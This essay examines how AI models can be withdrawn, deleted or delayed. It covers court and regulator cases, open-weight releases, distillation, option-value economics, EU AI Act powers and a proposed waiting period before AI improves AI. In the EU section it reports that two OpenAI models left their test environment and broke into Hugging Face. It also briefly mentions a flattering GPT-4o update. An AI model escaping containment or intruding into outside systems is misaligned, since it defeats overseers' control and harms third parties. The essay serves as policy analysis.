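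In 2014, OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which some OkCupid executives were investors. The FTC began investigating only after a newspaper report in 2019. Clarifai, which the agency did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. It then told Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. If the models dated from soon after 2014, Clarifai had probably already made most of the money it would ever make from them.

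South Korea has been firmer. In January 2025 its privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether Apple customers would have enough money to pay for their purchases. According to the regulator's announcement (PIPC, 2025), another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied the data without proper consent. Kakao Pay first sent records in 2018 to help build the model, then sent data on about 40 million people every day from June 2019 to May 2024. In June 2026 a Seoul court upheld the related sanctions against Kakao Pay (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The ruling supports the regulator's view of consent, but the court did not decide whether the order to destroy Alipay's model was lawful.

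In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement because ChatGPT could reproduce well-known lyrics in answer to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing unlicensed lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. The judges knew that training data is hard to remove from a model, but they still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences or retraining.

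A filter stops users from seeing the lyrics but leaves them in the parameters, which was part of what the court objected to. Retraining would address that objection but would be very expensive. A licence would be much simpler and would turn the case into one about compensation, as with California's Blue Cross plan.

The same court went further against Suno, a music generator, in July 2026. It ordered the company to stop storing six works in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The court also ruled on training that had taken place in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) noted that in August the Suno judgment was not yet final and OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

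Other courts may not follow Munich. A week before the OpenAI ruling, a British court decided in a case brought by Getty that a model's weights are not a reproduction of its training data, according to the law firm Herzog. On that view, a model may contain no unlawful copy to delete. OpenAI may also retire the models before the German appeal is decided. It has already withdrawn GPT-4o, one of the models in which the Munich court found the lyrics, from ChatGPT for its own reasons.

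European privacy regulators have been trying to settle some of these questions before training. Ten leading AI developers made or promised changes to their data protection practices after Britain's regulator intervened (Privacy Laws & Business, *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). In December 2026, large technology companies promised the Irish regulator that they would not train models on private emails and messages in Europe (Telecompaper, *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge*). The public doesn't know which companies made the pledge, so it is hard to check. If the companies keep it, they won't later need to remove those messages from finished models.

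### The Pentagon and Claude

A government can also remove a model from its own systems while leaving it available to everyone else. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

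The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This concern has some basis. In April 2025 OpenAI changed how GPT-4o treated its users without announcing the update in advance, and a military would not want a supplier to do that during an operation. But any company that controls its hosted model has similar power, so the risk is a weak reason for the Pentagon to exclude one supplier that openly asked for limits.

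Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

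To remove a model, a large organization's staff have to find every place where they use it, including inside other contractors' products, and then test a substitute. Restoring the model is also difficult. If Anthropic wins, a court can cancel the designation, but the Pentagon may by then have rebuilt its work around a competitor's model, and it would have no duty to choose Claude again.

### Weights that anyone can copy

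Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and made the weights public on November 4. Until then, it could still have decided not to publish them. By December 3, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

Moonshot took its main precaution against misuse before release, by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous model had scored 33 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The public therefore still received a much more capable hacking tool than before. Leaving data out is far easier than removing its influence later, but anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing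 material.

If Moonshot or a government regretted the release, three kinds of institution could still limit its use.

Hosting sites can take down the model's files, which would stop casual downloads. They can block exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, but a small change to a file produces a new fingerprint. Cloud companies could do more by refusing to run the model for customers, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people who could legally download one would struggle to run it on their own.

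Licences give a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms of use. They do little against a criminal who ignores them or a user nobody can identify. Some also cannot be withdrawn. The Apache License 2.0, which developers often use for open software, grants an "irrevocable" copyright permission. A developer can publish its next version on stricter terms, but people may keep using the old one.

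Export rules work best before publication, when a government can forbid a company in its jurisdiction to send a model's weights abroad. American export regulations generally don't cover software that its owner has already published. The US government also has little direct power over what a Chinese company publishes, though it could try to stop American firms from hosting that company's models or restrict sales of the chips that run them.

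Together these measures could make an open model slower, more expensive or legally risky to use. That would help much more against careless deployment by large companies than against a small group of skilled attackers, who need only one copy and somewhere to run it.

### Learning from another model's answers

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully solve the problem either, because other developers can copy some of its abilities through distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the provider later turns off the stronger model, the developer can't collect new answers but still has the old ones and the model trained on them.

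In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). The latter seems more plausible, because a company also needs capable engineers and a lot of computing power to use the American models' answers.

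Distillation would also complicate a deletion order. Suppose a regulator made a company destroy a model built from stolen photos or private messages, but a competitor had already trained its own model on that model's output. The Everalbum order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the customers' data, and a lawyer could argue that this wording includes the competitor's model. But that order bound only Everalbum and those acting with it. The regulator would have to find the competitor, bring it before a court, and prove where its training data came from.

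### What stays after a model is gone

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 restored the earlier model, but it could not reverse the flawed update's effects on people who had already used it. Somebody may have stopped a treatment or ended a relationship on its advice within those few days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update in connection with a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Not all such harm came from that update, and a few days' use would seldom be the only cause. A provider could still contact affected users or offer them help, but it would have to do so separately from changing the software.

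Withdrawing a model may change almost nothing for workers. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o in the API, OpenAI recommends a newer model as the replacement. A company that has handed part of its customer service to GPT-4o will probably move the work to that model or a competitor's rather than hire people back. Bringing the jobs back would require a decision about employment, which no deletion order has included.

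Competitors may also disappear before the courts finish. In a dispute over content from the legal research service Westlaw, a US appeals court ruled in 2026 against a startup that was already defunct, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Winning would not have revived the startup. Similarly, if a company loses its customers to a rival's unlawfully trained model, destroying the model removes the rival's product but does not bring the customers back.

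Withdrawing a model cannot retract knowledge that people have already published with its help. If someone uses a hosted model to find a flaw in widely used software and posts it online, the provider can close that person's account and even retire the model, but the flaw will remain until programmers fix it.

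## When to intervene in AI

OpenAI undid a bad update to ChatGPT in about a day, but nobody can take back a model's weights once other people have copied them. Regulators deciding how early to act on AI therefore need to consider how hard each possible mistake, including their own, would be to undo. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests and factories.

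### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a town can dam a valley for electricity. The dam is worth $20 million if the valley holds nothing special, but loses a net $12 million if the valley holds something valuable, such as a rare species. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a survey will settle the question in a year.

Building now is worth $4 million on average (half of $20 million minus half of $12 million), so the dam passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the town waits, it gives up a year of electricity worth $2 million but builds only if the survey finds nothing. Waiting is worth $9 million on average (half of $18 million), which is $5 million more than building now, because the town keeps the option not to build.

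Now suppose the town could remove the dam after a year and restore the valley, at a total loss of $1 million. Building at once would then be worth $9.5 million, slightly more than waiting. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the dam is permanent, even though the uncertainty is the same in both cases.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the general argument and called the gain from waiting "quasi-option value". In a similar result the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information, so the factory should earn enough to cover that loss as well as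 its construction cost.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the wait. If the town had no survey planned, it would lose a year's electricity for nothing. People learn about some products mainly by using them. For those products, a small, reversible trial is better than waiting or a full launch.

The argument does not favour regulation as such, because a rule can be harder to undo than the action it regulates. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights and the proposed rule only requires a month's notice, the government should delay the release. But it should wait for better evidence if the proposed remedy would permanently split a company that can roll back its hosted model overnight.

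In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described earlier AI policy as an attempt to keep options open while nobody knew what form the technology's effects would take. He now wants binding rules, with testing like that for cars, airplanes and drugs, and unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

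### A test for reviewing before release

A simple inequality shows when it is worth reviewing a product before its release:

*q × p × (hT + U) > (1 − p) × b × w*

The left side is the expected harm that a review would prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit that the public would lose by waiting.

- *p* is the chance that the product will do serious harm.
- *q* is the chance that a review catches the problem.
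- *h* is the harm per year while the product stays in use.
- *T* is the number of years until a later remedy works.
- *U* is the permanent harm that no remedy can undo.
- *b* is the yearly benefit if the product is safe.
- *w* is the number of years that the review takes.

Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, a review catches half of harmful products, and the harm and the benefit are each 10 units a year. These figures are invented. The table compares a version that would take ten years to remedy with one that the company could withdraw in about five weeks.

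| | Hard to undo | Easy to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a later remedy works (*T*) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Permanent harm (*U*) | 50 | 0 |
| Expected harm that review prevents | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a three-month wait | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Cost of a three-year wait | 27 | 27 |
| Longest wait worth its cost | 10 months | 2 days |

Both versions of the product are equally likely to be harmful and do the same harm each year. A three-month review is well worth doing for the version that is hard to undo, but not for the other. A three-year review is too long for either.

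Ten years is a reasonable value for *T*. Judge Boasberg ruled on Facebook's purchase of Instagram 13 years after the deal. By contrast, Waymo needed six weeks to update its cars after the construction-zone incidents.

The result is very sensitive to *p*. If the chance of serious harm is 1 percent instead of 10, the review prevents only 0.75 units of harm, less than the roughly 2.5 units lost by waiting three months. The review breaks even at a little over 3 percent if the other figures stay the same. Experts on AI disagree about *p* by far more than that, so two people can accept the formula and still reach opposite conclusions.

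The formula also assumes that a review never blocks a safe product. A cautious agency sometimes will, and the public would then lose years of benefits instead of months. The formula treats *q* and *w* as independent, although a longer review usually finds more problems. And it uses averages, so it gives no extra weight to a catastrophe a society could not recover from.

The formula has a term for permanent harm from the product, but it also needs one for permanent harm from waiting, which would favour faster release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would speed up medical research, delaying it for a review would lead to some deaths, which are as permanent as any harm the model might cause.

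### Tools that keep reversal possible

A regulator can also try to shorten *T*, the time a later remedy needs, instead of making everyone wait longer. Several tools from earlier cases either shorten *T* or extend the wait.

| Tool | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and waiting period | Time to object before the decision takes effect | Achieves little if nobody investigates |
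| Staged release | The chance to stop after seeing effects on a few users | Misses rare or slow harms |
| Renewable permit | Power to add limits without a lawsuit | Discourages investment if renewal is unpredictable |
| Hold-separate duty | A business or system that can still stand alone | Expensive, and the owner has little reason to do it well |
| Condition with reserved powers | The right to reopen a decision if the facts change | Companies may offer less in return |
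| Expiry date on a rule | An automatic end to a bad rule | Ends a good rule too |

US agencies finish most merger reviews within 30 days, which suggests that a notice requirement can catch a few harmful cases without holding up the many harmless ones. AI models are harder to review because their effects may depend on what users later build with them, and reviewers cannot simply look up market shares.

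Staged release works only if each stage lasts long enough for problems to be noticed before the next one begins. OpenAI finished releasing the update that made its model flatter users two days before it saw the problem. A longer first stage might have spared most users. It would help less with harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence, or harms that a single malicious user can cause.

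A hold-separate duty could apply to AI inside an institution. A benefits agency that hands its decisions to a model could be required to keep its old procedure working for a year, with enough staff who know how to use it. That would cost money, and it would look wasteful if the model did well. But the agency could then stop using the model without stopping payments.

Expiry dates need the most care because they can benefit the party a rule was meant to restrain. Steward, for example, made its land deal after its promise not to sell its hospitals had expired. An expiry date is safer on a restriction that might prove mistaken than on a promise that guards against an irreversible sale. Legislators can also require an agency to report on what a rule achieved before the rule can end, so that a useful protection doesn't lapse because people forgot about it.

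### What the European Union can now do

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator explicit power to withdraw an AI model. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. This power is stronger than the word suggests, because *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a company that deliberately or negligently ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A company might still prefer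 to fight the fine in court than withdraw its best product.

Before making a request, the Commission can hold formal talks with the developer and turn any promises it makes into binding commitments. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it must run its investigations, and three of its provisions address problems that defeated regulators elsewhere:

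- In an emergency, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. It needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage.
- It can ask for the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including the weights, and can make the developer turn off logs that would show what the inspectors did.
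- It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if it supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

Unlike the FTC in the Meta case, the Commission can issue a temporary order without first persuading a judge. But this emergency power depends on a suspected violation, so the Act does not require every model to obtain a licence before release.

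Developers must also notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The page describes informal technical talks as the Commission's "first tool of choice". Talks are sensible for ordinary disagreements about paperwork, but they can also use up the period when a model is easiest to withdraw.

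The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

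The Commission is less certain to notice a problem in time. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pressing for more active enforcement, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

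National authorities handle most products built on these models, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, as it stood in April 2026, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must make the company fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system in its own country. The ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months.

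The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority demand changes to a system in a high-risk use if it endangers people, even when it meets every requirement. A company whose system complies at launch may therefore still have to change it later.

These powers work best on hosted models, because the Commission cannot collect copies of published weights.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

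In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei proposes a US law that would let the government intervene before an AI model is released. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its sale.

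The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people understanding how. He thinks such self-improvement may soon be possible.

This step is a good candidate for delay because mistakes in it could spread. If a company discovers a hidden fault in a model that has already helped build the next two, it has to check those models too, perhaps with tools the faulty model wrote. Waiting would also do less harm than the formula above suggests, since customers could still use the company's existing models during the delay.

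Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei called an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends as a sign of competitive pressure. The gap is also the best argument for a law, because if Amodei's own company will not adopt the full wait alone, other companies are unlikely to.

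Two analyses estimate how much time the wait would buy:

- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day version he gives about two and four weeks.
- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

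The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a very wide range, and that he generously assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

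If the estimates are roughly right, the proposal falls well short of Amodei's goal. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay, in which he hoped slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". Being able to extend the wait could matter more than how long it is at first.

But calendar time is an incomplete measure, because the value of a wait depends on what people do with it. Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland's model suggests this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. But Amodei says the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. He doesn't say how serious they were. If even a few would have let someone steal a model's weights, fixing them was worth far more than a three-day delay.

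A legal waiting period should therefore include work, such as the testing and embedded evaluation that Amodei proposes. In the formula, a 60-day wait with no testing has a cost but leaves *q* near zero.

### Objections to acting early

The most familiar objection is that early rules rest on poor information, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. For example, the AT&T decree's boundaries between services soon became outdated. Similarly, Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing AI means in practice, so policymakers in a hurry may adopt a flawed version.

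Regulators can make some early rules with very little foresight. They can require companies to give notice, give testers access or keep a working copy of the previous version without knowing which harm a model will cause. These rules also produce information that regulators need for later ones. Waiting doesn't reliably produce it, because a company with no duty to report can keep the evidence to itself.

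A power to block a model is harder to defend this way. Lifland accepts that officials will have to make contested judgments because risk assessment is so crude, but he prefers their judgments to those of companies about their own products. But governments can misuse such a power, as the court ruling on retaliation against Anthropic showed. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking decisions, and the risk of retaliation is a good reason to insist on one.

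Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep competitors out. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a conditional pause days after it filed confidentially to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The magazine noted that such warnings can look like business strategy to skeptics. Compliance costs can protect large companies even if nobody intends it, since a company with a thousand engineers can assign ten to paperwork more easily than a company with twenty.

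Lawmakers have tried to address this by exempting smaller companies. Some AI bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this spares them. The startups may be right if, for example, large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. The answer is to measure what small companies spend on compliance, which a legislature can do only if it is prepared to revise the law.

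The objection that regulation protects leading companies from competition applies less to a waiting period than to a long list of compliance duties. A waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leaders most and gives competitors time to catch up. Leaving an industry alone also doesn't guarantee competition, as Google's years of exclusive search contracts showed.

The objection that bad rules are hard to repeal is stronger. In 2021 the FTC asked Congress to fix the wording that later caused it to lose the Meta case, and Congress still hasn't done so. A badly drafted AI law might last just as long, with a new industry of consultants and compliance officers who want to keep it.

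Expiry dates help. Europe also offers some evidence that legislators can revise AI rules before the rules do much damage. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of an already regulated product. The postponement gives companies more time, but it leaves people unprotected for longer and penalizes companies that prepared early.

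Slow legislatures also weaken the case for delaying a rule. That case assumes the government can still make the rule later, which may no longer be possible once millions of people depend on the product. If Congress takes five years to correct a phrase in a law, it may not act quickly when an AI system turns out to be dangerous.

The American debate over preemption is partly about this risk. Some proposed federal laws would stop states from making their own AI rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they follow the rules. A ceiling would make a federal mistake harder to correct, because no state could try anything stricter. With a floor, however, companies might face many conflicting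 requirements.

### Rivals who may not wait

The hardest objection to slowing down is that rivals abroad may carry on. If the United States slows down and China does not, Americans could lose the benefits of leading without avoiding the danger. Leicht thinks halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" even in competition at home, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

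If a share *r* of the harm would happen anyway because a rival would release a similar product, the review prevents only (1 − *r*) of the harm it would otherwise prevent. Under the formula, a three-month review in the hard-to-undo example stops being worthwhile once *r* passes 70 percent.

Foreign rivals weaken the case for reviewing ordinary consumer products less than companies tend to suggest. Review would prevent less harm if a rival released a similar product anyway, but customers would also lose less by waiting for the American version, because the rival's product, if safe, would presumably bring many of the same benefits. The company would bear most of the loss from the delay. Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to reviewing military uses and AI that speeds up AI research, where a short lead could grow.

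Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States still has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on technology exports to slow China down. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June it would support a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stopped on the same terms.

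Lifland thinks this underestimates the problem. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. That plan depends on the US government being able to tell what Chinese labs are doing and being willing to restart in time.

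Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, and neither can yet prove his answer. The case for a waiting period of two or three months doesn't depend on which of them is right. That period is short compared with most estimates of the American lead, and Congress could let the agency lengthen it, or shorten it if a foreign competitor came close.
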